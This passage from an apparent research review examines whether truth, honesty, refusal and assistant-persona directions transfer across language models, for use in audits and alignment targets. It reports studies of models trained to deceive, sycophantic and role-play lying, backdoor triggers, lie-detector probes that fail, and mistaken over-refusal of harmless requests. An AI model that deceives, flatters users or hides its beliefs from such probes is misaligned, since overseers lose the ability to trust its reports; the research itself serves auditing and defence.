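Part of this agreement comes from how the trees are built, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its closest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. The other links connect separate groups of inputs, but each tree contains only a few of the possible relations between distant groups. This seems too little to establish that models agree on global structure in general.

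To see how much distances matter, You and colleagues put both models' distances on a common scale and gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|log *D*ᴬ − log *D*ᴮ| / τ)

where *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are its lengths in the two models. Here τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link's weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1, but less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

At τ = 0.1, the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. At τ = 0.01, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Some drop was inevitable, since even a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37 at τ = 0.01. The upward trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is better evidence that distances do not converge the way neighbours do. The two papers therefore agree on this point, though they disagree about whether "local" is the right word.

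### Which properties recur in vision models?

An average over a thousand pictures doesn't show which properties models share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues studied this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they made a table *S* of the similarities between photographs and approximated it as *WW*ᵀ, where *W* gives every photograph a non-negative score on each of 50 dimensions. One dimension might group animals and another red things.

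Each dimension is a list of scores for the same photographs, so Mahner and colleagues could compare dimensions across models without needing common axes. They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, calculated the squared cosine similarity of each match, and corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score across all the other models.

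The 8,100 dimensions had scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Fitting the dimensions of a single model several times gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal ones recurred imperfectly. The average scores for trained models and several controls were:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Other trained networks | 0.196 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
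| Raw pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

The dimensions that trained networks share therefore come mostly from training. But untrained networks agreed with each other at least as much as trained ones did, presumably because they processed the same pictures with similar architectures. Agreement between two models is not enough to show that either has learned a meaningful concept, so an auditor should check whether untrained versions agree just as well.

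Among trained models, the more universal dimensions were also easier to interpret. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a kind of object or another semantic concept. Mahner and colleagues also used the dimensions to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Predictions from the more universal half of each model's dimensions were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. These results modestly support Wentworth's assumption that networks and people divide up the world in similar ways, though only for everyday objects.

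Universality did not correlate reliably with a model's size (0.08) or accuracy (−0.04). This is hard to reconcile with Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable vision models are more alike. But the two studies used different measures, and many of Huh and colleagues' 78 models were trained on small or synthetic image datasets, so some of the less capable models may have differed because of their unusual training data.

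In Mahner and colleagues' results, breadth of training seems to matter more than size. Models trained on single tasks, such as removing noise or estimating depth, had low universality. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar models trained on diverse objects. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet instead of the standard one made no difference. These results fit the task-generality explanation better than the capacity one.

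Further training can also change how much a model has in common with others. Training vision models to match human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of nine cases. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, matched language models less well after fine-tuning on image classification.

### Neighbourhood agreement and alignment targets

If a developer finds that one model groups deceptive statements together, and capable models tend to agree on which inputs are neighbours, the next model may well group these statements too. The developer then has some reason to search it for the same concept. Comparing pictures with captions is a harder test than comparing two language models trained on similar text, because the language models have far more information in common. A score of 0.16 is therefore a poor guide to how well a target would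 carry over from one language model to the next.

However, the agreement has to hold on relevant inputs. Any text without the trigger might have nearly the same neighbours in a backdoored model as in a clean one. An auditor interested in honesty should compare the models on honest and dishonest statements about the same subjects, not on an average over Wikipedia captions.

Two models can place every statement among the same neighbours without sharing a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the four-cluster example, horizontal position separates them in model A. The same rule in model B classifies geography statements correctly and medical statements incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%. Training a new linear probe on model B wouldn't solve the problem, because no straight line there separates all the true statements from all the false ones. The lack of a global trend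 therefore matters for alignment targets that refer to a single direction, because that direction has to work across subjects that may be far apart in activation space.

Even with a CKA of 1, two models can use different directions for the same concept, because CKA compares dot products between activations, and rotating all of a model's activations leaves those dot products unchanged. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". Transferring a direction to another model requires estimating that transform first, usually from both models' activations for the same inputs. Since distances do not agree across models, the developer also cannot assume that a probe's threshold or a steering vector's strength will suit the new model.

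It can also be unclear which concept the models share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a signal occurs with two different things, correlation alone does not determine whether it represents one of them, the other, or "either". For example, two models might both group true statements together, but the signal could equally represent statements that most people believe. A test set without popular misconceptions could not distinguish the two possibilities. The paper recommends analysing what a representation does in a task.

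None of the scores in these studies measures whether the shared structure affects a model's behavior. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension from their description of a model, without changing the network itself, and found that universal dimensions accounted for no more of the model's similarity table than the others did. Testing whether a recurring concept affects the next model's answers still requires a causal intervention in that model.

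## Directions for truth and honesty

Honesty is probably the most natural internal target. Developers want reliable answers to questions they can't check themselves, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The system might instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept.

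An internal target could avoid this problem, for example by requiring that the model never assert something while its internal truth signal reads "false". This assumes that the model has a single truth signal, which model B in the four-cluster example lacked. Researchers disagree about whether real language models have one.

### Training a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe:

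1. They collect simple statements, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activation at the final full stop, where the model has been able to take in the whole sentence.
3. They subtract the average activation and fit a direction *w* so that σ(*w · h*) is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

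The fitted *w* is the truth direction for that layer. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so researchers need controls. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROC was 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.50 to 0.58 for the same model with random weights, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

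*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 and checks how accurate a classifier could be from wording alone. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier using wording alone was 49% accurate. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements were 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" turns every true comparison into a false one, so a probe that had learned which pairs of numbers go with "true" would get every "smaller than" statement wrong.

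### Negated statements and the choice of layer

Negation causes a similar problem. Poulis and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time (AUROC close to 0). Their performance on negated statements recovered in the middle layers.

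A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the model has a general truth signal of size *a*τ along one direction, and a signal of size *b*τ*p* along another direction at right angles to it. The second signal reverses under negation. In plain statements *p* is always 1, so the two signals agree perfectly and a probe trained on the difference of averages uses both. Up to a constant, its score is

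(*a*² + *b*²)τ for plain statements, and (*a*² − *b*²)τ for negated ones.

The probe therefore inverts whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Poulis and colleagues measured both signals, following earlier work by Bürger and colleagues. At layer 7, the reversing signal explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general signal about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general signal dominated.

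Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negation to the model instead. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but a probe can beat chance and still make many errors. Bao and colleagues also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals evenly matched, so a deeper layer might have worked better.

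The truth direction also depends on the prompt and the task. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question in many layers. A probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France") scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that negation and a change of source text cause failures in medical question answering, but that changing the register leaves the truth direction mostly intact.

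### One direction or several?

The main evidence against a single direction comes from *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). They tested three models, from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families, on seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics, and trained a probe on each dataset to detect whether the model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between two similar general-knowledge datasets, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most other pairs had a similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. Probes trained on six datasets also did poorly on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the other six directions could match the seventh dataset's own direction.

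"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for the geometric result. Unrelated directions in the Qwen model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. The failures of transfer are more convincing, but they concern whether the model answered correctly rather than whether it can recognise a true statement. A model that makes an arithmetic slip, for example, may have no internal sign of the error.

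Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They failed on two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question on its own. It then sees the question again from a user who claims expertise and prefers another answer. If it switches to the user's answer, this counts as a lie.
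- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so a true one counts as a lie.

Probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on these. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has directions of different generality, some that work in every domain and others that work in only one. After removing the general directions from the activations, they still found directions that classified one domain accurately and were near chance on the rest.

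The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the specialised ones. Performance dropped more when they left a dataset out of training.

A direction can also work on every domain in its training data without corresponding to a single concept. Suppose truth about geography moves activations along one axis and truth about medicine moves them along a perpendicular one. The direction halfway between the two classifies statements about both subjects correctly, even though the model represents them separately. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, as one would expect if the model represented truth separately in each domain.

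Ying and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their general direction, because it detected lies but worked poorly for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how far the log-probability of a correct answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Steering with domain-specific directions increased this gap by 0.05 on average, but steering with the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions. Still, a target requiring that "the truth direction governs the model's answers" might fail for the general direction even in the model where researchers found it.

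#### Comparing two truth directions

Ying and colleagues also propose a better way of comparing directions. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension equally, even if activations hardly vary along it. Their version weights the dimensions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

Two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the variance of the activations is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by variance is 0.83, and the probes would usually agree. Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

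This is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that domain and is nearly always correct on it, so any probe that agrees with it will also do well. The measure is still useful for an auditor, who could otherwise mistake two equivalent directions for different ones.

#### Labels that remove shortcuts

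Some failures of transfer come from shortcuts in the training data. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter, for example, a probe can learn length instead of correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word is right, so the answer's length or style doesn't help. They trained small neural networks as probes on one trivia dataset and tested them on two others, in three models. Probes trained on the new labels did better than those trained on the usual ones in five of six tests, though the AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.74. The two designs also read activations at different positions, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

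Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal, because their small networks usually beat linear probes. But their labels put linear probes at a disadvantage. The labels mark whether the added word is right, which means "True" for a correct answer or "False" for a wrong one. This is the XOR problem again, so even if the model had one perfect direction for correctness and another for the added word, no linear probe could combine them, while a small network could. The result therefore doesn't show that correctness itself lacks a direction.

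### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Ying and colleagues found that it also makes the model represent sycophancy less like other types of truth. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 for the 70B chat version and 0.59 for the 8B one. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. They suggest that this change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether reversing it would make a model less sycophantic.

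The direction for plain factual truth barely changes during post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the activations of its Instruct version. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the Instruct model itself. Across six topics, the two probes' accuracies never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering it with its own, and results for Mistral-7B were similar.

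A target for simple facts could therefore survive post-training, while one meant to cover telling users what they want to hear might not. An auditor who rechecked the probe only on statements about cities would not notice if the second target had failed.

### When the truth seems to disappear

When a truth probe stops working, the model may no longer represent the truth, or it may have learned to hide it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the way researchers fit the probe can also make it fail. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the correct bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

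Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for. The labels fit both equally well. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the answer the game calls for will rank every case backwards, even if the true bit is still easy to find. Training only on affirmative statements about cities creates the same ambiguity, because the labels fit both the general truth signal and the one that reverses under negation.

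Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, while a probe fitted on both scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled examples of deception. A developer who has not yet caught the model lying may not have such examples. The prompt also directly stated the bit that the probes were meant to recover, so the second probe may have just read a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit from a comparison. A probe fitted on both groups could still recover it in deeper layers, but Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably in that setting.

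Refitting the probe for each condition can also produce misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals. Under one instruction, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe kept from another prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both scored perfectly on allies. The older probe isn't always better, though, because some probes fitted on the stated bit scored well below chance when the model had to infer the bit.

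Jayabahu does not claim that this explains other researchers' failed probes, but it is a reason for caution about the sycophancy result. Ying and colleagues compared probes fitted separately to the base and chat models, so part of the drop could come from the fitting. Finding the true bit also does not mean that the model uses it. Steering the deceptive Gemma model along the direction that perfectly identified the bit made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

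### True statements and honest models

Even a perfect truth probe would not necessarily measure honesty. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. On easy questions, a probe for one will therefore look just like a probe for the other. Separating them takes cases such as these:

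| What the model does | True? | Matches its belief? | Follows instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an easy question correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats a misconception that it learned in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther | No | No | Yes |
| Says Paris is in France after being told to lie | Yes | Yes | No |

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used cases like the last two to test existing probes. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the statement suits a character it is playing. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes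 scored below 0.4, so they mostly preferred the wrong answer in the right brackets. The exception was a probe that gave reversed readings on other tests.

They then built a new probe, mainly by adding examples to an existing training set of simple facts. In these examples, the prompt tells the model to answer a yes/no question incorrectly, but the labels still follow the facts. The score on the bracket test rose from 0.105 to 1.000, which is unsurprising because in the new examples, as in the test, the true answer differs from the obedient one. The score for telling true from false answers under a role-play prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976, which is better evidence because the training data included no role-play characters.

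The definition of a lie matters as much as the examples. When a prompt tells the model to be dishonest, von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as the lie, while Ying and colleagues count a true one. Probes trained on these definitions should give opposite readings for the same sentence. Ying and colleagues' all-domain probe can't be a probe for literal truth, because it has to classify true statements in the expectation-inverted cases the same way as false statements elsewhere.

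Other probes are meant to detect the intention to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish an instruction to be honest from one to be deceptive, each followed by the same factual statement. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe could not just detect whether the statement was true. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. On ten deception datasets, the best general-purpose pair of instructions raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this required choosing the pairs by their test results. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for that.

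It is also hard to be sure what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about, which would make the labels wrong. A model's factuality signal can also change with context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replays conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which the AI comes to describe itself as a god. The signal stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation.

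A target that refers to "the honesty direction" is underspecified even for a single model. The developer has to say whether the target concerns true statements, sincere ones or the absence of an intention to deceive, and what counts as a lie in role-play. The probe's training examples are part of the target's definition because they settle cases that the word "honesty" leaves open. If two auditors trained probes for two models on different examples, they could find different directions and mistake a difference in their data for a difference between the models.

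## Refusal and the assistant persona across model families

True and false statements appear throughout a language model's training text, but developers use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and speak as a helpful assistant. Meta, Google and Alibaba did this separately for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, starting from different base models. If similar training goals produce similar mechanisms, an auditor should find the same internal signals in all three families.

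### One refusal direction or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal in many chat models. As with truth directions, a common way to find it is to subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. They concluded that the types are geometrically distinct.

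These cosines are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting the same average for harmless requests. If the harmless group and the ten refusal groups were all equally far apart, any two of the ten directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5, because they would be two sides of an equilateral triangle, which meet at 60°. The cosines therefore don't show whether the types of refusal have anything in common.

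Joad and colleagues tested each model on prompts, half of which it normally refused. Steering along almost any of the refusal directions raised the refusal rate to at least 85% in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, for both harmless and harmful requests. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left Qwen's rate at about 50%. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, one direction produced moral objections and another produced reminders that the model is not human. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama, and found a core of features common to many types of refusal and a longer list of features for particular styles or subjects.

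Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, give better geometric evidence for a common core. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. One set might ask for the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model can't know, and of a resident in the user's building, which it shouldn't give out. The matching harmless questions would ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Although each type of refusal has its own controls, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In every model, probes trained on safety refusals also worked fairly well on knowledge refusals (80% to 86% accuracy), but probes trained on knowledge refusals did much worse on safety refusals (58% to 63%).

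Families differ more in how they represent mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a single direction covered 74% to 80% of refusals of harmful requests in three models. Its coverage of mistaken refusals was 33 percentage points lower in Llama, but only 4 and 6 points lower in the other two.

The refusal direction also depends on the method used to compute it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares six methods in Qwen3-1.7B. The directions fell into two groups, depending on whether the method used differences between activations or effects on the output. Cosine similarities between directions from different groups were only 0.09 to 0.27. One probe's direction distinguished refusals as well as any other method's but had the least effect on the model's behaviour.

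### The same method in five families

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, studied why models that refuse a request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools, such as one for placing trades. They applied the same method to models from five families. In each model, they computed a direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, and tested whether it predicted unsafe tool calls. They also added this direction to activations for harmless requests, scaled to the model's average gap between the two kinds of request.

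| Model | Layer used | Harmless requests refused after adding the direction | AUROC for predicting unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 33 of 40 | 33% | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 26 of 32 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Command-R-7B | 26 of 32 | 41% (half the outputs were garbled) | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51 of 62 | 1% | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67 of 80 | 24% | 0.86 |

The direction carried information about unsafe calls in every model, but adding it had very different effects across models. Weakening the signal reduced refusal in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but increased it in Qwen and Gemma. A target requiring the refusal signal to govern whether the model declines would therefore hold in some of these models and fail in others, even though a probe would find the signal in all of them.

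Some of this variation probably comes from how Gupta and colleagues chose the layer. They took the one with the largest raw difference between harmful and harmless requests. Activations generally grow from layer to layer, so this rule favours late layers, and all five choices were 81% to 84% of the way through the network. The 2024 method also checked that intervening on the direction leaves the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. Only Command-R's direction passed this check. Some other layers would have passed in Qwen and Llama, but none of the candidates did in Mistral or Gemma. Joad and colleagues chose layers by testing them on separate prompts, and their directions did induce refusal in older Qwen and Gemma models. Gupta and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that no direction governs refusal in Qwen or Gemma. They do provide good evidence that a fixed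 rule for finding such a direction can fail without warning.

The strengths were even less comparable. The gap between harmful and harmless requests was about 7 in Mistral and 18,500 in Gemma, largely because the two models' activations differ in scale. Adding the full gap had almost no effect in either model, so Gemma's larger number doesn't mean its refusal signal is more powerful. An alarm threshold of 5 might be reasonable for Mistral, but it would be a tiny fraction of the gap in Gemma.

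### Where the refusal mechanism sits

Son and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B the same additional refusal training, then looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shared by knowledge and safety refusals. The top five heads were at least 80% of the way through Llama and Qwen, but between 12% and 60% of the way through Gemma. Because the additional training was the same, the difference presumably comes from the original models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a similar contrast in smaller models, where a probe for refusal worked best in the deepest layers of Qwen and Llama but at layer 19 in Gemma.

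The training method also changes the refusal mechanism. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating good answers, by imitating answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and by learning to prefer the better of two answers. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The preference training used a different set of prompts, so differences in data don't easily explain this pattern.

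The circuits depended on both the method and the base model. After plain imitation, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect in Llama, while many components had similar effects in Gemma. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods. Nguyen and colleagues used only one seed, so some of these differences may be random. The side effects of steering toward refusal also differed greatly between models. At a strength of 10, steering reduced the accuracy of Llama trained by plain imitation from 35.5% to zero on general-knowledge questions, whereas Gemma's stayed between 53% and 55% even at higher strengths.

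### What the refusal decision responds to

Two models can have similar refusal signals that respond to different things. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this by transferring part of the model's internal state, along directions that represent moral content, from one request to a matched one. In OLMo-3-7B, transferring 16 of these directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal, no more than a single direction for harm did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar transfer reproduced 79% of the effect on moral judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal.

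Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow cue for harm, whereas refusal in Llama draws on moral content more broadly. If so, a request that is wrong but doesn't look harmful might trigger refusal in Llama but not in OLMo. The OLMo result comes from only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal included zero, so the contrast needs a larger test.

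OLMo's developers also published its base model, so Reblitz-Richardson could look for the origin of the refusal direction. The base model's closest equivalent had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final direction, compared with about 0.07 at most for comparable random directions. The directions for moral content changed much less, keeping a cosine of about 0.76. Post-training therefore seems to build most of OLMo's refusal direction. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused many requests and responded to refusal directions taken from their chat versions. Both results could be right, since a base model may respond to a direction that it seldom uses. But if post-training builds the direction largely from scratch, there is less reason to expect it to be the same in different companies' models.

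### The Assistant Axis

The assistant persona is the character that a chat model adopts by default. In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, proposed a direction that measures how far a model is from this default. They computed it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. They instructed the model to play each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, while answering 240 questions. With five versions of each instruction, this gave 1,200 responses per role.
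2. They used another language model to select the responses that were fully in character, and averaged the activations over those responses to get one vector per role.
3. They asked the same questions without assigning a role, and averaged those activations too.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default average.

At each layer, the axis is therefore

*v* = (mean default activation) − (mean of the role-playing activations)

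Lu and colleagues also analysed the role vectors without using the default. The first principal component, the direction along which the role vectors vary most, had a cosine with the Assistant Axis above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models and above 0.60 at every layer. Because the models have no common axes, the researchers scored every role by its cosine with the component and compared the scores. These correlated at above 0.92 between every pair of models, with evaluators and consultants toward one end and bards and ghosts toward the other. Agreement fell quickly for later components. Scores on the third correlated at 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, with almost no correlation between either of them and Gemma.

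The first component is very similar across the three models, but they all played the same roles. Lu and colleagues warn that this component won't necessarily be the Assistant Axis in every model, and recommend using a difference of averages instead. In *The Granularity Axis* (2026), for example, the social roles range from micro to macro level, and the first component mainly follows that scale. The scale's cosine with the Assistant direction was only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in a Llama model of similar size. An auditor who defined the persona as the first principal component could therefore measure something else after changing the list of roles.

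Unlike OLMo's refusal direction, the Assistant Axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The principal components were also nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma, but both versions processed the same responses, so part of this similarity could come from the text rather than from a persona in the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for traits such as "evil" form early in pretraining and remain effective after post-training, although they drift.

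The axis affects behaviour in all three models, but in different ways. Steering away from the assistant end made Qwen more likely to invent a human life story, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters and Llama did both about equally. The traits closest to the default persona also differed: calm and methodical in Gemma, but strategic, patient and diplomatic in Llama.

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ on the axis. With *v* scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation *h* by

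*h* − *v* · min(*v · h* − τ, 0)

If τ is 10, the method moves an activation at position 7 up by 3 and leaves one already above 10 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The best layers were at similar relative depths, about 70% to 90% of the way through each network, so location sometimes carries over. The threshold came from each model's own activations.

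### One model in 31 languages

A direction can differ between languages within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Because all the axes come from one model, their cosines are directly comparable. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743.

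Two English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, so random variation explains little of this. Dividing 0.378 by √(0.969 × 0.886), a standard correction for noisy measurements, raises it only to about 0.41. Languages with a larger share of web pages tended to have axes closer to the English one. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma 2 27B and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was an exception in Qwen, at 0.62 despite its large share. Unchecked machine translation may have contributed to the differences, especially in languages with little training data.

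The axes still seem to concern the same general concept. Yoo and colleagues used a method that describes a direction using words the model tends to produce. In 26 of the languages, the first word the method selected was "recommendations" or "policies".

In all 30 non-English languages, the average default activation was below the minimum that Lu and colleagues' method sets for English, so a monitor using that threshold would flag the ordinary assistant as out of character in all of them. Refusal may be more consistent across languages. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, but they also cite a study in which the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages.

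### Specifying the recipe

For both refusal and the assistant persona, the procedure for extracting a direction has carried over between models better than the direction itself, its strength or its location. Relations between directions may also carry over. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares 536,130 pairs of concept vectors within each of three models and finds that the results agree enough to use one model in place of the others for broad questions about which concepts are close together.

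A target could therefore specify how to find the direction, including the prompts, the rule for choosing a layer and a causal test of the result, and have the auditor recompute the direction and threshold for each model and language. Even a direction that passes the test may not be the only correct one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar persona axis only as a measurement scale, "not as a canonical or unique" direction.

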